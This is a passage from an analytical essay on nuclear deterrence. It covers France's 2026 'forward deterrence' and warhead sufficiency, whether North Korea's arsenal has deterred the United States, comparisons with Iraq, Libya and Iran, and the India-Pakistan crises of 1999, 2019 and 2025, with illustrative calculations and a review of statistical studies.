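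Macron insisted that France was not joining an arms race and did not need to match anyone else's arsenal. He said it needed only to make any adversary, or any combination of adversaries, certain of suffering damage from which it would not recover. Like Ailleret, he did not limit the force to one enemy, though he spent much of the speech on Russia.

Macron also introduced "forward deterrence" (*dissuasion avancée*), under which allies can take part in French nuclear exercises, support French nuclear operations with conventional forces, and host French nuclear-capable aircraft for limited periods. Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark have joined the discussions. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, lists all of these except Britain as possible hosts for the aircraft. Hosting also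 benefits France, because an attacker would have to look for bombers on airfields across Europe as well as at a few French bases.

France does not share with its allies the decision to fire, the planning, or the definition of the "vital interests" it would use nuclear weapons to protect. Macron said the allies would not get a guarantee in the strict sense either, because a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce the enemy's uncertainty. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, notes that France's 1972 defence white paper already accepted that events outside French territory could affect its vital interests, but that later attempts to discuss this with European partners often achieved little.

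Gallois would have recognised that when France's weapons are meant to deter an attack on Germany or Poland, the prize is larger and France is less likely to fire. Suppose, on the scale of the earlier example, that the prize is worth 40 units and the chance of retaliation is one in four. Even if French warheads could destroy the attacker's whole country, worth 100 units, the expected loss would be only 25, so no number of warheads would be enough. De Gaulle's question about whether the United States would trade New York for Paris now applies to whether France would trade Paris for Warsaw. By refusing to give a guarantee, France avoids making a promise it might not keep, but its allies have less to rely on.

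### Sufficiency applied or abandoned?

The French government presents the change as continuity. *Time for Strategic Clarity*, from the French Ministry for the Armed Forces and Veterans, describes the doctrine's fundamental principles as unchanged for more than sixty years. This description glosses over Fourquet and the Pluton missile's deployment and retirement. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) also treats the speech as an update of Gaullist policy. CSIS concludes that the change doesn't end strict sufficiency, because sufficiency always depended on what the force could do, not on a fixed total.

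That is right about missile defences. Suppose 80 per cent of French warheads could once get past an adversary's defences and only 60 per cent can now. France would need about 387 warheads instead of 290, a third more, to get the same number through. With only 290, it could do less damage than the rule calls for. France could also improve its warheads, and it is doing so. The new M51.3 submarine missile carries a warhead that Macron described as optimised to penetrate all defences. If it works as well as he claimed, it weakens the case for building more.

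His other reasons go beyond maintaining the old requirement. A force that must punish two adversaries at once needs more warheads even if neither has defences. CSIS says 290 warheads might have been enough to deter France's potential adversaries, but allies used to American ideas of deterrence needed to see a larger number. Earlier presidents explained strict sufficiency in terms of the damage an enemy would suffer, so it does not cover warheads built to reassure allies.

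Macron also set a higher standard of damage than Gallois, who asked only that an attacker lose more than France was worth. Macron promised that no state, however vast, would recover, and said that one submarine carried nearly a thousand times the power of the first nuclear bombs. De Gaulle's "mortal wound" was already closer to this than to Gallois, but it brings the French standard nearer to McNamara's assured destruction than to the few bombs that Bundy thought would be enough. A government with such a high standard can justify many more warheads whenever an adversary builds interceptors. Outsiders could see when France exceeded its warhead ceiling while the ceiling was public, but now only the French government can tell how many of the new warheads are meant to get through defences and how many are meant to impress its allies.

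## What has North Korea's arsenal prevented?

France built its nuclear force while an American army protected it, so it is hard to tell which of the two restrained Moscow. For North Korea, the American army is an adversary. The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, and the United States has kept troops in South Korea since, yet nobody has invaded the North. But North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until October 2006, so for most of that time something else must have kept its enemies out.

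### Sixty warheads, or 57, or 120

Kristensen and Korda's estimate of about 60 warheads is one of several. On 19 August 2026 President Trump told reporters that North Korea had 57 "very powerful" nuclear weapons, the first time he had given a number. Within a day Ahn Gyu-back, the South Korean defence minister, told parliament that the usual figure was 80 to 120. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026), he later said that this figure came from a private research institute and was not an official assessment.

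Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Kristensen and Korda count only assembled warheads, though North Korea probably has enough fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) for at least 90. Ahn did not say whether his range, which fits the 90 better than the 60, included bombs that North Korea could build but has not, and Trump gave no source.

The rest of the disagreement is about uranium. Foreign analysts cannot count warheads, so they estimate how much fissile material North Korea has made and guess how much of it has gone into weapons. The plutonium is fairly easy to estimate, at about 40 kilograms, because it comes from a reactor that satellites can watch. Uranium enrichment is much easier to hide. North Korea has an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and possibly others elsewhere. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter puts the stock of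 highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025 at between 330 and 1,860 kilograms.

Few of the warheads could threaten the United States. Kristensen and Korda list four types of intercontinental missile in service but give no number of launchers, and they know of no public evidence that North Korea has produced a working warhead for any of them. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles and might have 50 by 2035. The missiles have the range to reach the United States, but in the tests up to 2025 North Korea fired them almost straight up so that they came down in nearby seas. Outsiders have therefore not seen whether a warhead would survive re-entry after a full-length flight.

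Suppose, in the arrival formula, that a fifth of the missiles survive a first strike and half of the survivors work. Ten intercontinental missiles would then deliver one warhead on average, with a 65 per cent chance that at least one arrives. American interceptors would lower those odds. Fifty shorter-range missiles with the same chances would deliver an average of five warheads to South Korea or Japan, and at least one would almost certainly arrive. These values are invented, and the calculation assumes that missiles fail independently, but with any plausible values a warhead would be far more certain to reach Seoul than Los Angeles.

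### Early use, with a threat in reserve

Analysts generally think North Korea plans to use nuclear weapons early in a war it is losing. They expect it to fire shorter-range ones at military targets in the region to stop an invasion, and to hold back its long-range missiles to threaten American cities if the United States retaliated or sent more troops. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this kind of posture asymmetric escalation. It is nearly the opposite of China's early posture. North Korea's capital is about 150 kilometres from the border, which leaves no room for a people's war, and its army is badly out of date.

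American governments have said repeatedly that Kim Jong Un's regime would not survive using a nuclear weapon. His threat to use one is therefore quite believable if an army is marching on Pyongyang, but much less so in a dispute over fishing waters.

This plan needs more weapons than minimal deterrence does, because North Korea would have to use some on the battlefield and still have enough left to threaten cities. Victor Cha, a former American negotiator quoted by the US security news site The Cipher Brief, believes that Kim wants an arsenal the size of Britain's or France's. In November 2026 Kim visited two nuclear material plants, one recently opened and the other being enlarged. He asked for more low-yield weapons and said it was important to station them in different areas because his country shared a border with its most dangerous opponent, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat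 (2026), citing North Korean state media.

A North Korean law of September 2022 permits a nuclear strike if an attack on the leadership or the nuclear command has begun or seems imminent, even if the attackers use only conventional weapons. If an attack endangers the command system, the forces are to strike "automatically and immediately" according to a plan made in advance. The law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons, and South Korea has openly prepared to kill the North's leaders in a war. Without the automatic provision, one accurate missile might have been enough to prevent the order to retaliate.

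The law does not explain who would fire or how they would know that Kim was dead. If officers can launch without him, an attacker gains much less by killing him, but a false report of his death could start a nuclear war. If they can't, the provision is a bluff. Shin Seung-ki, an analyst at a South Korean state defence institute, warned in December 2026 that Kim himself could misread events and use nuclear weapons by mistake, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026).

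### Half a century without the bomb

In January 1968 North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, and held its crew for eleven months. In April 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed all 31 people aboard. The United States did not attack in either case, though North Korea had no nuclear weapons and was decades away from testing one.

This history makes it hard to interpret the absence of an American attack in the twenty years since 2006. If the risk of an attack had been 2 per cent a year all along and the bomb had made no difference, there would still have been a 67 per cent chance of twenty years without one. The absence of an attack is therefore very weak evidence that the bomb prevented one. What American leaders considered doing, and why they decided against it, is better evidence.

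The United States came closest to attacking North Korea's nuclear programme in 1994. That spring North Korea unloaded reactor fuel at Yongbyon containing enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. William Perry, the US defence secretary, had his staff draw up a plan to bomb the site. He and his aide Ashton Carter later wrote that they had been confident of destroying it but worried about the war that would probably follow. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, commanders told President Clinton to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first ninety days. Perry recommended sanctions and reinforcements instead. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and worked out the outline of a deal, and in October North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors.

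The 1994 crisis is an imperfect example of deterrence without nuclear weapons, because American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The Cipher Brief, citing the CIA, dates North Korea's first weapon to that year. But nobody had seen North Korea test one, and the casualty estimates that impressed Clinton were for a conventional war.

By 2017 North Korea certainly had nuclear weapons. That year it tested its most powerful bomb and its first intercontinental missiles, though it was still doubtful whether the missiles could deliver a warhead to the United States. Trump threatened it with "fire and fury", and American officials discussed a limited strike that the press called a "bloody nose", but the United States again did not attack. Steve Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist, told a journalist in August that there was no military solution,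 because nobody could show him how to protect the millions of people in Seoul who might die from conventional weapons in the first half hour. He greatly exaggerated the numbers, but he named conventional weapons as the obstacle, much as Clinton's advisers had.

Both crises ended the same way, so the outcome does not show what the weapons added. But they did change what an attack could achieve. In 1994, one raid on one site might have set the programme back by years. In 2017, the United States would have had to find warheads and missiles scattered around a mountainous country, and a limited strike would have left most of them intact. By then, the arsenal had probably ruled out a limited strike, even if conventional weapons had already ruled out larger attacks.

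The weapons also gave Washington its main reason for considering an attack. Both crises were about the nuclear programme, and the Soviet threats against China in 1969 were partly about China's. In August 2017 Senator Lindsey Graham reported Trump as saying that if there had to be a war to stop Kim's missiles, people would die in Korea and not in America. That reasoning favours attacking before the missiles can reach the United States. Any assessment of whether the arsenal prevented an American attack must therefore also count the risk of attack that building it created.

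### Guns, China and a poor prize

North Korea's artillery is the strongest rival explanation for American restraint. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, and roughly half of South Korea's people live in and around the city. RAND researchers estimated in 2020 that nearly 6,000 North Korean guns and rocket launchers could reach major South Korean population centres and kill many thousands of people in an hour. The artillery was already there in 1969 and 1994, when North Korea had no usable nuclear force, and the people who took part in the decisions repeatedly mentioned it.

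But artillery has limits that nuclear weapons do not. The defenders can shelter, and once the launchers start firing, the defenders' guns and aircraft will destroy many of them. South Korea has been buying weapons to suppress the artillery. Artillery also threatens South Koreans and the Americans who live among them, which might restrain Washington less than a threat to American cities would, as Trump's reported remark implies. The distinction between artillery and nuclear forces is fading, however. The Korea Times reports that the North has moved 600-millimetre rocket launchers towards the border, and Kristensen and Korda list that weapon among those that may be able to carry a nuclear warhead.

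China is another reason to be careful about crediting the arsenal with preventing an invasion. It sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to fight the Americans in Korea in 1950, and since 1961 it has had a treaty with the North that promises military help against an attack. In August 2017 the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that China should stay neutral if North Korea fired first at the United States, but should step in if the Americans and South Koreans tried to overthrow the North Korean government. An American president who planned to occupy Pyongyang had to expect Chinese troops even if Kim had no nuclear weapons. North Korea has also had a defence treaty with Russia since 2024.

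The United States also had little to gain from attacking North Korea, a poor country that would be very costly to occupy and rebuild. Even a modest risk to Seoul may therefore be enough to deter an attack. The only thing American leaders badly wanted there was an end to the nuclear programme, which became harder to achieve by force as the arsenal grew.

These explanations are enough to account for the years before North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and probably for most of the years since. The arsenal matters more if one of them weakens. China might abandon Kim, for example, or a border clash might grow into a war that South Korea was winning. The allied armies would then have to decide whether to advance on Pyongyang, and their best reason to stop would be the chance that Kim would fire a nuclear weapon rather than be overthrown.

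### Iraq, Libya and Iran

People who think nuclear weapons saved North Korea usually point to three governments that did not have them.

| State | Nuclear position | Means of hitting back | Great-power protector | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Programme dismantled after the 1991 war | Weakened army; suspected chemical weapons | None | US-led invasion overthrew the government |
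| Libya, 2011 | Gave up an early-stage programme in 2003 | Very little | None | NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow and kill Muammar Gaddafi |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Highly enriched uranium but no known weapon | Missiles that could reach Israel and US bases | None willing to fight | Israel and the US attacked in both years |
| North Korea | About 60 warheads | Artillery near Seoul; nuclear missiles | China, and Russia since 2024 | No attack |

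Iran is the most informative of the three because it was the closest to a bomb. Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American aircraft bombed three of its nuclear sites. A month before the Israeli attack, Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to the appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter. Weapon-grade uranium is usually enriched to above 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is already done at 60. In early 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and the conflict was still unsettled that November. According to Soha's *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump nói lý do không gặp Chủ tịch*, a Vietnamese news report, Trump that month put off a decision on new strikes until after New Year and said he would do the same again because Iran could not be allowed a nuclear weapon.

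Iran's experience counts against Boyd's suggestion that fissile material alone might deter the United States. Iran had plenty of it, and the material gave Washington a reason to attack. Hagerty's idea that India and Pakistan deterred each other with bombs they had not yet assembled also looks less general than it did, though the gap in power between those two countries was smaller than the gap between the United States and Iran. A state seems to be in most danger when it is close enough to a weapon to frighten its enemies but cannot yet use one against them.

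The contrast does not show that nuclear weapons alone explain North Korea's safety, because the table's last row differs from the others in every column. North Korea has warheads, but it also has artillery near the huge city of Seoul and a powerful neighbour, China, that has fought for it before. Iran could hurt Israel and American bases with conventional missiles, but Israel is about a thousand kilometres away and has some of the best missile defences in the world.

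North Korea may have been able to finish its bomb because it was already hard to attack. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in a single raid and suffered little in return. William Perry, the US defence secretary, had a plan for a similar raid on North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1994, but did not use it because North Korea could retaliate against the South. If governments that are easy to attack lose their nuclear programmes before completing them, those that end up with weapons will tend to be the ones that were already safer. A study comparing states with and without nuclear weapons would then find that nuclear states are invaded less often, even if their weapons had no effect.

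The cases are also selected. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and nobody invaded it. Cuba has survived beside the United States for more than sixty years without a nuclear weapon of its own. Gaddafi's fall depended on an uprising at home. NATO might have hesitated to help the rebels if he had kept his nuclear programme, but in 2003 the programme was so far from producing a weapon that he might still have had nothing usable eight years later. A fair test would include every government the United States seriously considered attacking, and the American reasons for attacking or not. There are few such cases, and the governments that expected to be attacked were also the ones most likely to try to build a bomb.

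American leaders have been willing to use force to stop a hostile state from getting nuclear weapons, but they have not tried to take them by force from a state that already had them. Disarmament agreements did not protect Iraq or Libya for long. This history gives Kim's government a strong reason to keep its weapons, though it doesn't prove that they have kept him safe.

### What Pyongyang says it learned

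North Korean officials have said publicly for years that disarming invites invasion. When NATO began bombing Libya in 2011, the foreign ministry said that Libya's 2003 disarmament deal had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, state media cited the fates of Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, recommended the "Libya model" for North Korean disarmament, and Pyongyang's angry reply nearly stopped the first summit between Trump and Kim.

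In the first weeks of the war with Iran, Kim claimed that events proved "how just the strategic option and decision of our state were" in refusing to disarm. John DeLury, a historian of Korea quoted in The Cipher Brief, thinks the war confirmed North Koreans' belief that a nuclear weapon may be the only way to avoid an American attack, a belief they had held since the bombing of Libya, the invasion of Iraq and even the Korean War. In June 2026 Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, called the country's nuclear status irreversible and a "line of no retreat", according to The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister says Pyongyang's nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026).

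Kim has an obvious interest in claiming that his weapons have restrained Washington, since his people have endured decades of poverty and isolation for them. But he probably believes it, because his government has accepted heavy sanctions and turned down large offers of aid to keep the weapons. His sincerity is evidence about what he will do next, but much weaker evidence about what restrained Washington, because he has no better access to American motives than anyone else.

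### Sanctions, exercises and an unopened letter

Nuclear weapons have not spared North Korea from pressure short of war. Because of these weapons, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the first nuclear test and tightened them repeatedly until December 2017, when they covered most of the country's exports and limited its oil imports. North Korea now gets around many of them with Russian payments for troops and ammunition, trade with China and stolen cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed it for stealing more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in 2026, which Kim Yo Jong denied, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea says dialogue with US option but not must* (2026).

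The arsenal has not ended joint American and South Korean military exercises either, although North Korea has for decades called them rehearsals for invasion. In August 2026 Trump said the drills were "very insulting" to Kim and ordered the military to scale them back. Trump wanted a summit and had long complained about what the exercises cost, so the reduction may not have been a concession to a nuclear power. The Straits Times' *Trump says will meet North Korea's Kim in 2026* (2026) reports that Kim Yo Jong dismissed the reduction as unimportant.

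Kim most wants the United States to recognise North Korea as a nuclear power, which it has not done. In a speech in February 2026, he offered it peaceful coexistence if it accepted his weapons and "eternal confrontation" if it did not. Edward Howell, an academic interviewed for Newsweek in *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (Cole, 2026), thinks Kim will talk to the United States only if it accepts his weapons. The United States says it will make no concessions to North Korea without full denuclearisation.

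American officials may have been more flexible in private. Mint's *How Kim Jong Un gets away with building nukes and ghosting Trump*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes proposals they discussed before Trump's trip to Asia in November 2026. In return for limits on nuclear and missile tests, they considered a formal end to the Korean War and a statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear power nor call on it to disarm. If the report is right, the arsenal had led Washington to consider leaving out the demand for disarmament that had governed its policy for thirty years.

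Kim still refused to meet and, according to the same report, set conditions the Americans could not accept. Earlier, White House officials had someone press a letter from Trump on a North Korean diplomat in a Manhattan street. The diplomat later threw it down unopened in front of an American at a UN meeting. A Trump administration official denied any effort to arrange a summit, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip* reports that the White House said its policy on denuclearisation had not changed. Analysts interviewed for The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026) think Kim had little reason to provide a photo opportunity when Russia and China were already supporting him.

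On 1 and 2 December Kim made the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader in 44 years, and neither government's account of his talks with Xi Jinping mentioned the Korean peninsula. In The Korea Times' *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (2026), a senior South Korean official said this silence did not mean that China accepted the North as a nuclear power, since China had joined the United States and Russia in a declaration against nuclear proliferation the month before. He also said Washington had assured Seoul that it would not recognise the North as a nuclear state. He expected the next clues to come from US-Chinese talks at the G20 summit in Miami later in December and from North Korea's year-end party meetings.

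## What can a stronger state still do to a small nuclear power?

In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles at air bases in Pakistan, which has about 170 nuclear warheads, and Pakistan did not use any of them. A stronger state can still launch attacks like this on a small nuclear power, or impose sanctions like those on North Korea, because a threat to answer them with nuclear weapons is hard to believe.

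### When a threat to retaliate is believable

Firing a nuclear weapon at a much stronger state is close to suicide, so leaders can credibly threaten it when their government is about to fall, but not over a lost export market or a few buildings. They can still make lesser attacks dangerous by raising the risk that a crisis gets out of control, as Schelling suggested. How much risk a government will run depends on the stakes. Suppose it would lose *S* by giving in and *L* in a nuclear war, and would get what it wants by standing firm if there is no war. It should then stand firm as long as the chance of war is below *S*/*L*, by the same reasoning as the earlier comparison of *G* and *p* × *L*. The values below are invented, and each government measures stakes and losses on its own scale.

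| Dispute | Highest risk the weaker state accepts | Highest risk the stronger state accepts | Who should give way |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Overthrow of the weaker state's government | 90/100 = 90% | 10/200 = 5% | Stronger state |
| An air strike on a militant camp | 2/100 = 2% | 10/200 = 5% | Weaker state |

Political scientists call this comparison the balance of resolve. The arsenals are the same in both disputes, but the weaker state cares far more about its survival than about a camp. Winter-Levy gave the example of the United States and Russia in his 80,000 Hours interview. The American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage on the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

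The balance of weapons also matters because it affects *L*. If the stronger state could destroy or intercept enough warheads to cut its loss from 200 to 50, it would accept a 20 per cent risk instead of 5 per cent. It should still give way over the weaker state's survival, but it would win more disputes over intermediate stakes. This assumes that each side knows the other's limit. In practice, a weaker government has good reason to exaggerate how much it cares, and a stronger one may dismiss a threat that turns out to be serious.

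### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 Glenn Snyder pointed out that nuclear weapons can make small wars more likely by making big ones less likely, an effect known as the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, either can attack on a small scale without much fear of escalation. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, compares the nuclear threat to a ceiling on escalation, with room to fight underneath it.

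Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, treat this as one of four kinds of nuclear crisis. They sort crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to fire first | Staircase: leaders choose each step, possibly including a nuclear one | Firestorm: fear of the other side's first strike drives rapid escalation |
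| Weak incentives to fire first | Stability–instability: limited fighting is fairly safe | Brinkmanship: the side willing to run more risk wins |

A very unequal nuclear balance can give both sides more reason to fire first. The weaker state may fear losing its weapons unless it uses them, and the stronger state may be tempted to destroy them. The United States therefore has less reason to expect that fighting would stay limited if it bombed North Korea than India has when it bombs Pakistan, whose arsenal is almost as large as India's.

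The political scientist S. Paul Kapur has questioned whether the paradox explains conflict in South Asia at all. He argues that Pakistan took risks because India feared that a war would turn nuclear. If India had been sure that a conventional war would stay conventional, it could have answered Pakistan's support for militants with an invasion, and Pakistan would have had a strong reason to stop. Kapur's account helps explain why India has not invaded, while the paradox helps explain why India, confident that it can control escalation, has still bombed Pakistan.

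### Pressure in small steps

A stronger state can also divide a large demand into small ones, which Schelling called salami tactics. In the example above, a weaker state facing a single loss of 20 should accept up to a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war to prevent it. If the stronger state takes 2 at a time, the weaker one should accept only a 2 per cent risk at each step, even though it will have lost the same 20 after ten steps. A state with a long lead in AI could put pressure on a nuclear-armed rival in the same way.

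The weaker state can try to stop this by announcing a line and treating any step across it as a threat to everything behind it. Its opponent may not believe that either, and will probably test the line with a minor violation. But the risk to the stronger state adds up over many small steps. If each has a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, ten have a chance of almost 10 per cent, about twice what the stronger state in the example would accept. Its leaders may judge each step separately and take the success of the last one as proof that the next is safe.

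### What the statistical studies found

Three well-known studies have tried to measure what nuclear weapons do for their owners.

Earlier research recorded only whether a state had nuclear weapons, so a country with one bomb counted the same as one that could retaliate after a first strike. Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter?*, criticizes this as an "existential bias" and sorts the smaller nuclear powers by posture instead. The postures are assured retaliation, asymmetric escalation and a "catalytic" posture, in which a state uses its weapons mainly to draw in a powerful friend, as South Africa planned to do. Narang then compares how well states with each posture deterred armed conflict.

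States that threatened to use nuclear weapons early against an invading army, a posture called asymmetric escalation, faced fewer conventional attacks. Assured retaliation, the posture of China and India, did not reliably prevent such attacks. Merely having nuclear weapons did not protect Israel in 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked its forces in the territory it had occupied six years earlier.

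Narang's evidence is limited because only two of his states, France and Pakistan, adopted asymmetric escalation, and the American army was also protecting France. Pakistan adopted the posture in 1998 while India's stayed the same, and Narang (2010) used this change in *Posturing for Peace?* to isolate the posture's effects. He thought it had discouraged India from retaliating with conventional forces, but India has since struck Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025. States also choose their postures, and critics in H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Roundtable 7-17*, a discussion of Narang's later book, argue that a state's security situation explains most of these choices. If so, the situation might also explain how often the state is attacked.

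In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied 52 "crisis dyads", each of which records how one nuclear state fared against one nuclear opponent in a crisis. The side with more warheads won 54 per cent of the time and the side with fewer won 15 per cent. The advantage remained after he controlled for conventional strength and for which states get into nuclear crises. Kroenig argues that this is because a state that expects to lose less in a nuclear war will run a higher risk of one.

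The 52 dyads represent only 26 contests from 20 crises, because each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed the data and called the result "extremely unrobust", because reasonable changes to the coding or the statistical model made it disappear. They think an assured second strike matters more than a larger arsenal. In another H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued that Kroenig had not answered the long-standing case that superiority matters little when both sides can destroy each other. That leaves open whether superiority helps against a state with only a few vulnerable weapons, where it might spare the stronger side most of the damage.

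Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 demands to change the status quo that states made between 1918 and 2001 and backed with military force. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear weapons don't help a state make others give something up. A state can't use them to seize what it wants intact, and using them as punishment would do too much harm to its own interests.

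They think nuclear weapons are more useful for defence than for coercion. This fits Schelling's view that deterrence is easier than compellence. But their data contain only attempts at compellence, so the claim about defence rests on theory and other evidence. They also count every compellent threat by a nuclear state, whether or not anyone mentioned nuclear weapons. A low success rate could be partly because nuclear powers make more ambitious demands.

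### Why the studies disagree

Kroenig's article and Sechser and Fuhrmann's, published in the same journal issue (CNAS 2014), measure different things, though they seem to contradict each other. In Kroenig's data, a state can win by keeping what it already has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change, most of them made outside confrontations between two nuclear powers. A larger arsenal might therefore help a state keep what it has without helping it gain more.

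With so few cases, the results depend heavily on how each one is coded. Kroenig counts the Cuban missile crisis as an American victory, although Khrushchev obtained a promise about the missiles in Turkey. Recoding three of the stronger side's 14 wins as draws would lower its success rate from 54 to 42 per cent. A commentary from the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, argues that conclusions about nuclear leverage depend on a few key cases, which do not include the crises over the Congo and Angola. Bell and Macdonald expect results to vary with the choice of cases, because a "firestorm" crisis and a limited border clash have different dynamics.

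States also choose which crises to enter. Suppose that in 100 disputes, fear of the stronger side's arsenal makes the weaker side give in 60 times before anyone issues a public threat. The other 40 involve unusually determined opponents, and the stronger side wins only 10 of them. A historian would find 40 crises and a 25 per cent success rate, though the stronger side got its way in 70 of the 100 disputes. The record can also overstate the stronger side's success, if stronger states start only the crises they expect to win.

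Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that neglect of this selection problem has misled both camps. When states can back out of a dispute early, those that remain are well matched in commitment and capability, so nobody can predict the winner. Downes and Glaser separate these crises from threats that surprise the target, which has no chance to back out. Kroenig tried to correct for selection, as did Sechser and Fuhrmann, but a full correction would require a list of the disputes that never became crises, which nobody has.

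### India and Pakistan in 1999

India's wars and clashes with Pakistan show in more detail what a stronger state will risk. India has an economy roughly ten times the size of Pakistan's and much larger armed forces, but it can't be sure of destroying Pakistan's nuclear weapons. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) counts six militarised crises between the two countries since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

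Pakistan, the weaker side, started the first conflict. In early 1999 its soldiers, whom the government described as Kashmiri militants, crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts near Kargil, above an important Indian road. From May, India attacked the posts with infantry, artillery and aircraft. The Indian government ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control, although this meant frontal assaults up steep slopes and left supply bases on the other side untouched. India had opened a second front in 1965, but it didn't do so this time. Pakistan kept its air force out of the battle. In July, under American pressure, the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw.

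In the 1999 Kargil War, Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not deter India from fighting to retake territory on its side of the Line of Control, and they did not help Pakistan keep it. The weapons may have kept the war local, but India's leaders also had a good diplomatic reason not to cross the line, because their restraint won American support, which helped force Pakistan to withdraw.

### The air strikes of 2019

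On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Twelve days later Indian jets bombed what India said was a militant training camp near Balakot, in Pakistan proper. This was the first time one nuclear state had used air power on another's territory. India avoided military targets and called the strike pre-emptive. It claimed to have killed a large number of militants, but satellite pictures showed little damage.

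The next day Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs near Indian military sites in Kashmir. Pakistan said it had deliberately aimed at open ground. Its air force also shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. India reportedly prepared to fire missiles at Pakistan, but Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March and the fighting stopped. Each government could tell its public that it had hit back. Both had been lucky, because the fighting would have been much harder to stop if a bomb had killed a group of senior officers or if the pilot had died.

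### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. In *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructed what followed and warned that both governments had made claims nobody could verify.

On 7 May India struck nine sites it linked to militant groups. Most were in or near Kashmir, but two were in cities deep in Punjab, Pakistan's political and military heartland, where India had not attacked since the war of 1971. India again avoided military targets. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, perhaps four, though it claimed six. Clary suggests that India may have lost them partly because it had chosen not to attack Pakistan's air defences first, in an effort to avoid escalation.

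Pakistan apparently sent waves of drones into India over the next two nights, and India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars in reply. Because Pakistan denied sending the drones, its public saw India's reply as new aggression. On the night of 9–10 May India struck at least eleven military sites, including Nur Khan air base near the capital. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, with little visible effect. The two armies agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May after American officials intervened.

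Both sides still held back a good deal, and fewer than 200 people died. Clary found no evidence that crewed aircraft crossed the border. Ground forces fired across the line in Kashmir but did not try to take territory, and they did not fight south of Kashmir. The navies did not take part. India denied a rumour that it had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills.

The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said afterwards that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would strike militants wherever they were. Pakistan said its counterstrikes had denied India the freedom to do so. McClafferty, who drew on 30 interviews with experts and former officials, found that people in the two countries disagreed about when the crisis had begun and how strong the incentives to use nuclear weapons had been. India's confidence that it could attack may therefore have rested partly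 on a misreading of Pakistan. American officials seem to have been worried. Vice President J. D. Vance called Modi on 9 May after receiving what CNN described as alarming intelligence, though its content is not public.

India launched a ground raid just across the Line of Control in 2016, a single air strike in 2019, and cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases in 2025. Each operation went further than the last, but none was large enough for a nuclear reply to make sense. Pakistan's arsenal does not deter limited strikes. It may still deter an invasion, since Indian armies crossed the international border in 1965 and in 1971, when they helped half of Pakistan break away as Bangladesh, but have not done so since the nuclear tests of 1998. However, India's aim in the recent crises was punishment, which didn't require holding territory, and Pakistan's army would inflict heavy losses on any invader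 even without nuclear weapons.

### Sanctions and economic decline

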